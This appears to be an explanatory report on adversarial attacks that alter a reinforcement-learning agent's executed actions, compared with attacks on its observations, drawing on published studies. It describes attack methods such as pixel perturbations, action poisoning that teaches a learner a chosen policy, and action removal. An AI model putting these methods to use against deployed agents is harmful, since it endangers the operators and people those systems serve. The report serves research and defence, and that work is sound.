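# Attacks that alter a reinforcement-learning agent's actions, and how they differ from attacks on its observations

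## Background: how an agent acts, and where an attacker can interfere

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, to make a series of decisions. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result (the reward), and over many attempts adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the decisions. Researchers have trained such agents to play Atari games and Go, steer vehicles and robots, and manage energy use.

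A reinforcement-learning agent acts by issuing commands that a device or program, such as a steering motor or a game engine, carries out. An action attack changes a command before it reaches that device or program. The attacker doesn't alter the agent or what it perceives, but the agent's sensible decision results in a different movement. Early research on attacking these agents focused mostly on observation attacks, in which the attacker falsifies what the agent perceives and the agent then makes a bad decision itself.

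### One step of the agent's loop

Agents work in discrete steps. At step t:

1. The environment is in some state sₜ, which covers everything that bears on what happens next.
2. The agent receives an observation oₜ of that state, such as a camera image or a set of sensor readings.
3. The policy π, the rule that turns observations into actions, outputs the commanded action aₜ.
4. A device or program carries out the executed action ãₜ.
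5. The environment moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ and produces a reward rₜ.

The standard theory has no separate fourth step. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) starts from the usual definition of a Markov decision process, the mathematical model behind nearly all of this work. The process consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule P, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. The letter a stands for both the commanded action and the action that takes effect, because the ordinary model assumes they are the same. Under an action attack, the policy commands a but a different action ã takes effect, so the next state follows from P(s′ | s, ã).

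Many papers also drop the distinction between state and observation and write the policy as π(s), or as π(a | s) when it chooses actions probabilistically. This is why an attack on the "state space" usually means an attack on the agent's reading of the state. Such an attack leaves the true state unchanged until the agent acts on the false reading.

The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

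G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. An attacker who wants to reduce the agent's performance therefore has to consider more than the next reward, since a change that looks harmless now may lead to a bad state twenty steps later.

To judge an action by its long-run effect, researchers use the Q-function. Q^π(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy π from then on. It obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

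Q^π(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q^π(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the average over the possible next states s′ and the action a′ that the policy picks in each. Nobody knows the true Q-function of an interesting task, so training algorithms fit a neural network, called the critic, to estimate it. In a deep Q-network (DQN), the policy picks the action with the highest estimated value. Actor-critic algorithms keep a separate network for the policy and use the critic to train it. Some critics estimate only the value of a state and do not rank the actions in it. If a critic does rank actions, an attacker can use it to find the ones with the lowest estimated value.

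### A car with five steering values

The example used throughout is a car that has to keep to its lane. At each step, its policy receives an observation of the road and picks one of five steering values: −2 (full left), −1, 0 (straight ahead), +1 or +2 (full right). The reward is higher the closer the car stays to the middle of the lane.

The simplest action attack on this car changes a command to a neighbouring value, so that the policy commands 0 but the wheels receive +1. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) gives a continuous version, in which the policy chooses a steering angle α but the vehicle steers at α + ε. Neither attack changes the camera, the network or its weights. The attacker must be able to alter signals in the command channel, the path between the policy's output and whatever turns the wheels.

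### Where an attacker can intervene

An attacker can also interfere at points other than the command channel. In *The Faults in Our π∗s*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) went through the parts of a deep reinforcement-learning agent and asked what an adversary could do to each, mostly using a self-driving vehicle as the example. The table follows their list and uses the steering car as the example for actions.

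| Point of attack | What the attacker does to a driving agent | When it has an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Rearranges obstacles on the road, so that the car sees them correctly and takes a different path | In use and in training |
| Observations | Blinds the cameras with a laser, or alters the image before the policy receives it | In use and in training |
| Actions | Turns a steering command of 0 into +1 | In use and in training |
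| Rewards | Spoofs the GPS signal from which the system works out its reward for nearing the destination | In training |
| Training data | Edits the stored record of past steps from which the agent learns | In training |

Other authors divide the process slightly differently. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list five targets: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. An attacker who can alter the policy has already broken into the agent, which is a different problem from the one this report covers. Schott and colleagues classify interference with the environment by its timing. The attacker may shift the surrounding traffic just before the car's lane change takes effect, during the lane change, or after it is complete but before the car's next decision.

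Once training ends and the policy is fixed, the agent maps observations to actions without using the reward or the stored training data, so falsifying either at that point does not change what the car does. Observations and actions matter both during and after training, though the attacker gains something different in each phase.

An attack on an agent in use disrupts particular decisions or movements but leaves the policy unchanged. If the attacker leaves, the car drives as well as before from wherever it has ended up. An attack during training can do lasting harm because the agent learns from corrupted experience. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, designed one such attack on a DQN learning the video game Pong. The attacker first trains a policy that pursues the attacker's goal and builds a replica of the victim's network.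 As the victim trains, the attacker uses the replica to compute small changes to each game frame that make the attacker's preferred action look best, and the victim gradually learns to prefer it. According to their 2018 survey, the victim learned a policy that always loses in almost the same number of training steps it would have needed to learn to play well.

Some training attacks have no lasting effect. The same survey describes work by Han and colleagues on an agent that keeps learning while it defends a computer network. The attacker could flip the sign of the reward in at most 5 per cent of the experiences at each training step. This slowed learning, but given enough time the agent still found the best actions.

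Behzadan and Munir also discussed tampering with the actuator, the device that carries out the action, mainly as a training problem. If the executed action differs from the commanded one, the agent records the wrong action next to the outcome and learns from that error. This account leaves out the more immediate effect, that the car steers the wrong way. From here on, the victim (the agent under attack) is a trained agent in use, with a fixed policy, unless stated otherwise.

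### Budget, knowledge and aim

An attacker who could replace every command with any other would have full control of the car, so the more interesting attackers are those with limits. Papers express these limits as a budget. The budget may cap the size of each change, such as one notch on the steering scale per step. It may also cap the total over time, such as ten changed commands in a minute. For images, Behzadan and Munir give the examples of a maximum number of altered pixels per frame and a maximum of one altered frame in every N frames.

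When an observation or an action consists of many numbers, the attacker's budget also depends on how the changes are measured. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change, so a limit on it lets the attacker alter every number slightly. The ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so a limit on it lets the attacker make large changes to a few numbers. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used both limits to attack a Pong agent in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. The ℓ∞ attack changed the whole screen too slightly to see, while the ℓ₁ attack drew a fake ball below the real one.

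A budget on actions can also have a physical meaning. Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, suggest that it may stand for the energy it takes to influence an actuator, or for how noticeable the attack is. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed may have to make smaller changes than its energy allows, so a budget that is reasonable as an energy limit may be far too large for a stealthy attack.

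Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the victim's network and weights and can calculate exactly how the victim will respond. A black-box attacker lacks this access, but may watch the victim and learn from its behaviour, or train a substitute on the same task and use an attack computed against the substitute on the victim. Such attacks often transfer. In Behzadan and Munir's tests on DQNs, more than 70 per cent of the altered inputs computed against one network also worked on another.

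"Black-box" attackers can know very different amounts. In one of Huang and colleagues' black-box settings, the attacker knows the training environment, the learning algorithm and the network architecture, and lacks only the random numbers from which training started. In the other, the attacker also doesn't know the algorithm, but still has the training environment. Knowledge of the environment is separate from knowledge of the victim's network. An attacker who knows the rules of Pong can predict where the ball will be and plan several moves ahead, with or without the victim's weights.

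Finally there is the attacker's aim. An untargeted attack tries to make the victim do badly, which in practice means getting its return as low as possible. A targeted attack steers the victim to an outcome of the attacker's choosing. The untargeted attacker of the steering car is happy with any departure from the lane. A targeted one might want the car to leave the road at a certain exit. Schott and colleagues show that the mathematics is nearly the same in both cases: the untargeted attacker minimises the victim's reward, while the targeted attacker writes a reward function of their own, for example one that pays out for a crash, and maximises that. (In research on image classifiers, "targeted" means forcing one particular wrong label, and some papers on agents accordingly use the word for forcing one particular action. The broader sense applies here.)

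### From images to policies, and then to actions

The field began with image classifiers. In the early 2010s, researchers found that they could make a neural network mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. A policy that maps a game screen to one of a few moves is much like a classifier that maps a picture to one of a few labels, so it was natural to ask whether the same method would work on policies.

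Two groups demonstrated attacks on reinforcement-learning agents in early 2017, Behzadan and Munir in a January study of Pong and Huang and colleagues in a February paper. Each group has described its work as the first on attacks against a trained agent, but Huang and colleagues ran the broader test. They trained agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) using DQN and two algorithms that train policies directly, TRPO and A3C. They then froze the policies and altered the input at every step.

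The attacks used the fast gradient sign method, a technique from the classifier literature that takes little computation. It calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make the policy's preferred action less likely, then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 in many cases cut the agent's score by half or more. This is about a quarter of the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image can store, so the altered screen and the original are identical once saved as such an image. All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies, and DQN's were the most fragile. The attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less, but in most games they still did significant damage when computed against a substitute policy trained with a different algorithm.

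An attacker can add a quarter of a grey level to each pixel only from inside the software, between the camera and the network, because no camera would pick up so faint a change in the scene. Huang and colleagues raised the possibility of a physical version, such as paint on a road that confuses a car's lane-following policy, but they did not test one.

Most later work attacked the agent's inputs. Behzadan and Munir's 2018 survey lists the actuator as a weak point, but its table of published attacks has columns for observations, states and rewards and none for actions. One likely reason is that researchers borrowed their methods from attacks on image classifiers, which have an input to tamper with but no actuator.

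Control engineers studied attacks on actions before reinforcement-learning researchers did. Lee and colleagues cite work from 2016 on actuator attacks that an operator cannot detect, and work from 2018 on restoring a system to stability under such an attack. These studies start from explicit equations for the machine under control, whereas a deep reinforcement-learning agent has only a trained network.

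The two lines of research began to meet in 2019. That January, Tessler and colleagues studied agents whose executed actions differ from the ones they chose, and trained policies to cope with this. Their work covered physical disturbances as well as adversaries, since a sudden push on a robot, or a robot heavier than the one in the simulator, has much the same effect as an adversary who interferes with its movements. In September, Lee and colleagues studied the problem as an attack, in which a white-box attacker with a limited budget can alter the agent's stream of actions. Their comparison of methods lists five attacks from 2017 and 2018, all on the agent's inputs. The only methods it lists for actions are Tessler and colleagues' and the two that Lee and colleagues were proposing.

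## What counts as an action attack

A worn steering motor can change what the wheels do just as an attacker can, so a definition has to separate the two. An event counts as an action attack if it meets three conditions:

1. The executed action differs from the commanded one.
2. The policy and its observations are intact.
3. Someone chose the change in order to do harm.

The second condition rules out false observations, but it allows the attack to change what the agent observes. If an attacker turns a car's wheels to the right, the next camera image will show the car too far to the right. The image is accurate, so the observations are still intact. In the third condition, "harm" means an outcome that is bad for the agent's operator, whether a lower return or a particular outcome that the attacker wants and the operator doesn't.

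### The formal version

Schott and colleagues write the attack as a perturbation function Ψ, which takes the agent's action and the attacker's action and returns the action that takes effect. One step then runs as follows, with b for the attacker's action and ξ for the rule by which the attacker picks it:

1. The agent receives the observation o and commands a, drawn from π(· | o).
2. The attacker sees the state, the observation and the command, and picks b from ξ(· | s, o, a).
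3. The perturbation function combines the two into the executed action ã, drawn from Ψ(· | a, b).
4. The environment moves to the next state s′, drawn from P(· | s, ã).

Ψ describes what the attacker's position allows, and ξ describes how the attacker uses that position. Suppose an attacker can shift the steering by at most one notch. Then b is −1, 0 or +1, and Ψ returns a + b, limited to the range from full left to full right. In each step, the attacker acts after the agent, so it can base its change on the agent's command. Schott and colleagues also let the attacker see the full state, though they note that it is easy to let it see less.

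The transition rule P is the same as before. From the agent's side, however, a command now leads to different results:

P̃(s′ | s, a) = Σ Pr(ã | s, a) · P(s′ | s, ã)

The sum runs over all the actions that might take effect when the agent commands a. For this reason, Schott and colleagues class action attacks as changes to the environment's dynamics, along with attacks that move objects or alter the transition rule itself. Action attacks are the easiest of these to carry out in a simulator, because the attacker only has to edit the list of numbers in the command. Moving objects or altering the transition rule requires an environment built to allow it. However, an action attacker can only cause effects that some available action would produce, such as steering the car out of its lane, and so can't put a truck in front of the car.

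These four steps show the first two conditions, because ã can differ from a and π receives the true o. Ψ alone doesn't show whether the third condition holds, because random steering noise and a deliberate attack can have exactly the same Ψ and differ only in how ξ was determined.

### Forms of change, and what makes a change small

The mildest attacker adds a limited amount to the command, so that ã = a + δ with δ no larger than some ε. A stronger one replaces the command, so that ã = b whatever action the agent chose. Tessler and colleagues' two robustness models, which the section on defences explains, follow roughly the same division. Schott and colleagues also mention amplifying or reversing an action, which means multiplying it by some number. The effect depends on the command: reversed steering makes no difference on a straight road, where the command is 0, but sends the car the wrong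 way in a bend.

Any of these attackers may also act only at some steps and let the other commands through.

For a continuous command, the size of an attack is the distance between the original command and the altered one. If the policy outputs one steering angle, the limit might be two degrees either way, but if it outputs seven joint movements for a robot arm, the limit needs a norm to combine them, such as ℓ∞ or ℓ₁, as it does for images. Unlike pixels, the parts of a command may have different units, such as degrees for steering and per cent for brake pressure, and a norm will treat one degree as equal to one per cent unless somebody rescales them first.

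Discrete actions have a natural distance only if they have an order. The car's five steering values are ordered, so changing 0 to +1 is a smaller change than changing 0 to +2. With only two actions, the attacker can only swap one for the other, so no change is smaller than another. A warehouse robot that can scan a parcel, pick it up or go and recharge has no order among its actions, so the attacker either changes the command or leaves it alone. A budget for this robot can only sensibly limit how often the attacker changes a command, unless someone ranks the substitutions by the harm they do.

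### Hard cases

Suppose each command reaches the wheels one step late, so that ãₜ = aₜ₋₁. While the car holds a steady line, successive commands are equal and the delay changes nothing. When the car enters a bend, it goes straight for one step too long because the executed action differs from the commanded one. This is a fault if the network is slow, but an action attack if someone deliberately delays the messages, which they can do without being able to forge commands.

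A worn motor that delivers 90 per cent of the torque is also a fault, with ã = 0.9a. Schott and colleagues include differences in how actuators respond in the gap between a simulator and a real machine. Whether the motor changes the action also depends on how the action is defined. If the action is the electrical signal to the motor, it arrived intact and the weak motor belongs to the environment, but if the action is the torque at the wheels, the motor changed it. Both descriptions predict the same next state. Under the definition used here, the executed action is the one that takes effect, which is the torque, so a saboteur who weakened the motor by 10 per cent would be carrying out an action attack.

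A gust of wind fails the first condition, even if an attacker produces it with a fan, because it pushes on the body of the car while the wheels turn exactly as the policy commanded. A light gust may move the car as far as one notch of steering would, with the same result as an action attack, but none of the five steering values has the same effect as a gust that tips the car over.

The same reasoning excludes a rival agent that blocks the victim's path. The rival may intend harm and may greatly reduce the victim's return, but the victim's commands still take effect.

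Safety limiters change an agent's actions but are not attacks. Some agents have a "shield", a program that checks each command and replaces a dangerous one with a safe one. This meets the first two conditions for an action attack, because the executed action differs from the commanded one and the observations are intact. It fails the third because nobody chose the change to do harm, and that is true even if the shield clips an emergency swerve and makes a crash worse. If an attacker resets the shield's thresholds so that it clips every command to straight ahead, the shield becomes the means of an action attack.

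Finally, a passenger who grabs the wheel of a self-driving car to crash it is carrying out an action attack, even though he uses no computer and only his strength limits how much he can change the steering. Grabbing the wheel doesn't count as an attack if he does it because he has seen a child that the car missed.

The third condition matters in practice because a saboteur and a worn motor can produce the same wheel angles, but only the saboteur can wait for a sharp bend to do it. Testing the car against typical faults therefore does not test it against those faults at the worst possible time.

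### Changing actions while the agent learns

All the cases so far involve a trained agent with a fixed policy. If the agent is still learning, an attacker can use the same access to teach it a bad policy. Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, named this attack action poisoning and analyzed it mathematically.

In Liu and Lai's model, the attacker sits between the learner and the environment. The learner commands action a, the attacker substitutes ã, and the environment returns the reward and next state that follow from ã. Unaware of the substitution, the learner credits the result to a. This is the false record that Behzadan and Munir warned of, and Liu and Lai's attacker exploits it systematically to make the learner adopt a target policy. The attacker's cost is the number of steps at which it changes an action, and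 its loss is the number of steps at which the learner commands something other than the target policy's action.

A simple action attack swaps two actions. When the learner commands the best action, the attacker carries out the target action instead, and vice versa. The learner comes to prefer the target action because commanding it now brings the best results. But the attacker has to intervene at nearly every step for as long as the attack lasts, and the learner's expected reward does not suffer, because the attacker replaces each bad command with a good one before it takes effect. The harm would begin only when the attacker stopped intervening and the learner's commands took effect unchanged.

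The better attack never changes the target action. Suppose the attacker wants the car to steer +1 on a straight road. When the learner tries any other action, the attacker replaces it with the worst one available, say −2. The learner therefore records that steering straight ahead takes it off the road, and that +1, though poor, is the best it can do. As it chooses +1 more often, the attacker has fewer actions to change.

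A short argument limits the cost. Let Δ be the smallest gap, over all states, between the value of following the target policy and the value of the worst action there. Each time the learner departs from the target, the substitution makes it lose at least Δ on average, compared with what the target would have brought. A competent learner's total losses of this kind, its regret, grow more slowly than the number of steps T. If R(T) is a bound on the regret, then

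expected cost ≤ expected loss ≤ R(T) / Δ

So the better the algorithm is at learning from experience, the fewer commands the attacker has to change.

This attack requires the attacker to know the environment well enough to identify the worst action. Liu and Lai also designed a version that starts without this knowledge and estimates the worst action by watching states, commands and rewards. They tested it against three learning algorithms on a ring of ten positions with five ordered moves, from two steps left to two steps right. Across a billion episodes of ten steps each, the number of changed actions grew only logarithmically with time.

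The attacker can't teach every policy, however. Each state must have some action worse than the target action, which the attacker can substitute to make the alternatives look bad. The attacker therefore can't teach the worst policy this way without also changing the target action itself. The proofs also cover only small problems in which the learner can keep a table of every state and action. Later work has moved beyond this setting. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies continuous problems, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists studies of several agents learning together and of the limits of attacks that alter only rewards or only actions.

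Liu and Lai's method depends on the learner not knowing which action took effect. If the car had a sensor on the steering column, it could store the executed action instead of the commanded one. It would then correctly record that −2 led off the road. Some algorithms, such as Q-learning, can learn from actions they did not choose, so the car could learn correct values from this record. The attacker would still influence which actions the car tries, but could no longer make a good action look bad.

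Without such a sensor, the learner could try to detect the substitution from its results, but this is hard in Liu and Lai's test environment because a single unexpected result could be due to chance. Each move works as intended with a probability between 50 and 100 per cent. Otherwise, the agent lands at random on one of the five nearest positions, including its current one.

A trained agent with a fixed policy no longer learns from its record, so knowing the executed action helps it only if the policy takes that action as an input or a separate monitor compares it with the command. Otherwise, the car ends up further to the right than the command would have put it, and the agent steers back from there, as it would after a gust of wind.

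Researchers do not always separate these two situations. Liu and Lai list Lee and colleagues' work among studies of action poisoning, although Lee and colleagues attacked agents that had finished training. Readers therefore have to check whether the victim of an "action poisoning" attack is still learning.

### Removing actions before the agent chooses

An attacker can also remove options before the agent picks one. If −1 and −2 are removed, the car chooses the best of the remaining three actions and the wheels carry it out. The executed action equals the commanded one, so removing options fails the first condition. Schott and colleagues also treat a change to the set of actions as a separate problem and leave it out of their survey.

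Whether disabling an action counts as removal or as an action attack depends on whether the agent's list of available actions reflects the change. If an attacker disables left steering but leaves −1 on the list, the car can still command −1, but the wheels stay straight. This is an action attack that replaces −1 with 0. If the attacker also takes −1 off the list, the action has been removed, and the car can plan around being unable to turn left.

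*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) compared removing a victim's moves with replacing them in Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which a player can only pass or bet. A single learning program played both sides and kept learning during the attack, while an adversary learned which move to take away in each of the six situations the victim can face. Training alternated between 500 games for the player and one update for the adversary, repeated 20 times. A second adversary, given the same amount of training, could instead replace the victim's chosen move with another legal one just before it took effect. The table gives the victim's average reward per hand over ten runs, where the most a player can lose in a hand is 2.

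| Attack | Victim's reward per hand, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| None | −0.02 ± 0.07 |
| Learned replacement | −0.24 ± 0.09 |
| Learned removal | −1.01 ± 0.09 |

Kujur concludes that removing actions is four times as damaging as replacing them, because replacement leaves the agent able to choose and removal does not. That is true in this game, where removing one of two moves dictates the other. The adversary learned to make the victim fold a king, the highest card, when facing a bet, and call with a jack, the lowest. But choosing which moves to remove added little to the damage. When Kujur removed a move at random in all six situations, the victim's reward was −0.92, almost as bad, so most of the damage came from having no choices left against an opponent that kept learning.

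The result doesn't show that replacement is weaker in general, since in a two-move game an adversary that overrode every move could force the same play as one that removed moves. The gap may have to do with the victim's continued learning, because a learner can adapt to some replacements. If an adversary always swaps pass and bet in a certain situation, the victim can learn to choose pass when it needs to bet, and vice versa, much as in Liu and Lai's exchange. It can't learn to recover a move that the adversary has removed. A fixed policy can't adapt to swaps, so there is little reason to expect the same fourfold gap for a trained agent in use.

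Kujur came closest to testing a fixed policy in Leduc poker, a larger game with six cards, three moves and a maximum loss of 13 per hand. A victim that averaged +0.05 without interference fell to −0.58 when the removals began only after training had ended, and to −2.65 when it kept training under them. Retraining from scratch under the final set of removals gave −2.71, so habits from earlier training don't explain the loss. The loss is partly due to the opponent, which also learns and can exploit a player who lacks certain moves.

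In Leduc poker, the adversary's selection did matter. Removing actions in about 65 situations brought the victim down to −2.32 when the adversary had learned which situations to choose, and to −1.03 when they were chosen at random. This is some evidence that the third condition matters, since random removals resemble faults and learned ones resemble an attack. A grid game in which a predator chases the victim gave a similar result. Removing the move "up" everywhere made no difference because the victim found another route, but an adversary that chose a different move to remove at each position lowered the average reward from +0.70 to −0.58.

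All of these games have five actions or fewer. For a continuous command such as a steering angle, the equivalent attack would rule out a range of angles. Kujur did not test this and expects it might work quite differently.

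## Why changing an action differs from changing an observation

Suppose the steering car is in the middle of a straight road and its wheels turn to +1. The car moves to the same place whether an action attacker changed the policy's command from 0 to +1 or an observation attacker made the car appear left of the middle, so that the policy itself commanded +1.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, argue that the two attacks are essentially equivalent because each makes the victim behave as if it had a different policy. An observation attacker shows the victim a false observation õ in place of the true observation o, so the victim acts on π(· | õ) instead of π(· | o). An action attacker changes the probabilities of the executed actions directly. Both attacks amount to a change of policy because the environment receives only the executed action.

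This is correct for a single step, but it doesn't establish which new policies each attacker can bring about or what the victim observes afterwards. The victim sees the true result after an action attack, but its next observation may also be false after an observation attack.

### An unlimited action attacker can copy any observation attack

Suppose an observation attacker follows a rule ν that turns each true observation o into a false one, ν(o). An action attacker who may replace any command with any other can achieve the same result by doing the following at each step:

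1. Read the true observation o.
2. Work out ν(o), the false observation that the other attacker would have shown the victim.
3. Give ν(o) to a copy of the victim's policy and draw an action from π(· | ν(o)).
4. Discard the victim's real command and carry out this action instead.

In the first step of an episode, the executed action has the same probabilities under both attacks, so the next state and the reward do too. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the victim's expected return is the same under both attacks. The best unlimited action attack therefore does at least as much damage as the best observation attack, however large the observation attacker's budget.

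If the victim's policy has a memory, the attacker has to run the copy from the start of the episode and show it every false observation, because the victim's own memory contains the true ones. The two attacks also match only in their effects on the environment. An operator who records both the victim's commands and the executed actions could notice that they differ under the action attack, which doesn't happen under the observation attack.

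*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) computes the best attack of each kind on a small problem. The victim has 20 steps to cross a ten-by-ten grid from one corner to the opposite one. It receives 1 for each step at the goal and loses 20 whenever it enters a cell of lava. The attacker can interfere only in two areas at the edges of the grid, but can make any change there. The victim's return fell from 3 to −100 under the observation attack and to −160 under the action attack, equivalent to five and eight lava penalties. The observation attacker had to trick the victim into walking into the lava, while the action attacker could move it there directly. The copying argument implies that the best action attack does at least as much damage as the best observation attack, but it doesn't predict the size of the gap.

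An observation attacker can't reproduce every action attack, because it can only cause actions that the policy gives for some observation. If a car's policy outputs a steering angle of 0 whatever the camera shows, false images won't change its steering, but an action attacker can still steer it off the road.

### Budgets change the comparison

Most attackers have a budget, and the copying argument then fails. Take a policy that gives one definite command for each observation. An observation attacker with a budget of ε₁ can bring about any command in the set

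{ π(õ) : õ is within ε₁ of o }

whereas an action attacker with a budget of ε₂ can bring about any executed action in the set

{ ã : ã is within ε₂ of π(o) }

The set of commands the observation attacker can cause depends on how the policy responds to observations close to the true one. If it responds to all of them in the same way, the set contains a single command. Otherwise, it may contain as many as all five steering values. The action attacker's set has the same width whether the policy is good or bad, because this attacker doesn't need the policy to make a mistake.

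Neither attacker can always produce every action the other can. Suppose changing each pixel of one image by a quarter of a grey level makes the car's network command −2 instead of 0. An action attacker limited to one notch of steering can't cause that change. On another stretch of road, the network may command 0 for every image within the observation attacker's budget. The observation attacker can't change the steering there, but the action attacker can still change it to +1.

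A tiny change to an observation can have a large effect because a policy with discrete actions divides the possible observations into regions, one for each action. The attacker only has to move the observation across the nearest boundary, and the distance to that boundary does not depend on how different the two actions are.

Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, demonstrated this on a Pong agent that sees the whole screen. They described the game by four numbers, two for the ball's position and one for each bat, and let the attacker change one of them by a single pixel. The attacker learned by trial and error which change to make. The agent began with the maximum score, but after the attacker had trained for 500 episodes, the agent's score was close to the minimum. One pixel makes little difference to where a player should move the bat, so nearly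 all of this damage must have come from errors in the policy.

A smooth policy, one whose output changes gradually with its input, limits this effect. If the command changes by at most L units for each unit of change in the observation, an observation attacker can shift it by at most L·ε₁. An action attacker whose budget is at least that large can again copy the observation attack. For a car that steers back one unit for every 0.2 metres it is off centre, L is 5 units per metre, so a sensor error of 0.2 metres shifts the steering by one unit. For a neural network that takes images, L may be so large that this bound is of no practical use.

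Russo and Proutiere also proved a limit on the damage from an observation attack:

largest loss of expected return ≤ 2α / (1 − γ) · (R + γV)

Here α is the largest change the attacker can cause in the victim's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the largest possible size of a reward, and V is the largest expected return without an attack. If α is 0, the attacker can't do any damage. But the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and a victim that earns the maximum return of 100, the bound is 20,000α. Such a victim can't lose more than 100, so the bound is only informative when α is below 0.005.

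The bound is even less informative for deterministic policies. For these, α is 0 if the attacker can't change the command at all and 1 if the attacker can change it anywhere, even by a hundredth of a degree. Russo and Proutiere suggest that smoothness explains why policies trained with DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, were harder to attack in their tests. In the game MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, an attack of the same size reduced the agent's performance by 30 per cent with discrete actions and 13 per cent with continuous ones. Smoothness is a plausible explanation, but the bound doesn't prove it because DDPG policies are deterministic. The two versions of the game also differ in ways other than the smoothness of the policy.

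A smooth policy doesn't reduce the immediate effect of an action attack. An attacker who can add one unit of steering changes the command by one unit whether the policy is smooth or erratic. The harm depends on the road, since one unit may be harmless on a wide motorway but fatal on a mountain pass. Sun and colleagues therefore warn that an action attack may still ruin the performance of an agent that is robust to false observations.

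### Correction at the next step

*Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) concludes that steering a victim to a chosen goal is harder through its actions than through its observations. An attacker who alters observations can keep deceiving the victim, which then heads towards the attacker's goal without resisting. A victim whose actions are altered still sees where it is. If its policy is good, its next command will be a sensible response to the disturbance and may cancel it, an effect the paper calls a "correcting force".

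A simple model of the car shows when this works. Let y be the car's distance from the middle of the lane in metres, with positive values to the right. The car starts at y = 0, and each unit of steering moves it 0.2 metres to the side:

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + 0.2 · ãₜ

The policy commands −y/0.2, the steering that would bring the car back to the middle, but it can't steer back by more than 2 units. The edge of the lane is 1 metre from the middle. This is a simplified illustration, not a measurement. A real car has momentum, and turning its wheels changes its heading before its position.

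| Attack | Distance from the middle after each step (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add +1 to every command | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, … | Stays in lane |
| Add +2 to every command | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, … | Stays in lane |
| Add +3 to every command, with the executed action capped at +2 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | Leaves lane |
| Freeze the position sensor at −0.2 m | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | Leaves lane |
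| Shift every sensor reading 0.2 m to the left | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, … | Stays in lane |

When the attacker adds +1 to each command, the policy's first command of 0 becomes +1 and the car moves 0.2 metres to the right. The policy observes the offset and commands −1. The attacker changes that to 0, so the car drives straight on, 0.2 metres off centre, for as long as the attack lasts. If the attacker stops, the next command of −1 takes effect and returns the car to the centre in one step.

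Adding +2 works in the same way and leaves the car 0.4 metres off centre. At +3, the correction is no longer strong enough. The first command of 0 becomes +2 rather than +3 because of the cap. The policy then steers back as hard as it can, at −2, but the attacker turns this into +1. The car moves another 0.2 metres to the right at every step until it leaves the lane, even though the policy's observations are accurate.

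The frozen sensor has a similar result with much gentler steering. It always reports that the car is 0.2 metres left of the middle, so the policy always commands +1. The wheels carry out each command exactly, but the car leaves the lane in six steps because the sensor never reports that it has moved. When an action attacker added +1, the sensor still reported the first movement, so the policy could counter it.

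This seems to support Lee and colleagues only because the frozen sensor's error has no limit. By the time the car is 1 metre to the right, the reading is wrong by 1.2 metres. If the sensor error can't exceed 0.2 metres, the attacker can at best cause a steady offset of 0.2 metres, the same as from adding +1. The policy steers until the reading is 0, which happens when the true position is off by exactly the sensor error. So feedback also limits an observation attack when the sensor error is bounded.

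With larger budgets, the action attack can be stronger. At 0.2 metres per unit of steering, a sensor error of 0.6 metres corresponds to adding +3 to the steering. The sensor error leaves the car 0.6 metres off centre but inside the lane, whereas adding +3 drives it out. The action attack is stronger here because it can exceed the policy's largest correction, while the observation attack can only change the steering through the policy. For a policy with many weak spots, the observation attack might well be stronger.

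Correction also comes a step late. If a parked car is 0.3 metres to the right, a single +2 causes a collision before the policy can respond. McMahan and colleagues' lava is similar because the victim receives the penalty as soon as it enters the cell. Correction protects a victim only from errors it can undo, so an attacker who can choose when to act will look for a moment when the error is irreversible.

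Lee and colleagues' argument also assumes that the victim's policy is optimal. A trained policy may respond badly in positions it rarely reached in training, even when it observes them correctly. And an optimal policy is optimal only for the environment without an attacker. Under the steady +1 attack, the best response at 0.2 metres is to command −2, which brings the car back to the middle, and then −1 to keep it there. The fixed policy commands −1 and the car never gets back, because the policy chooses each command as if nobody will change the next one.

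In experiments on two simulated navigation tasks, Lee and colleagues' attacker steered victims to its own goals, though less often when the victim frequently gave commands at the limits of its range. These results show that correction isn't a complete defence. Because the attacker altered only actions, the experiments don't test the claim that observation attacks are stronger.

### The problem the victim faces

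The fixed policy does badly under the +1 attack, although a better response exists. The best response is harder to find under some kinds of attack than others.

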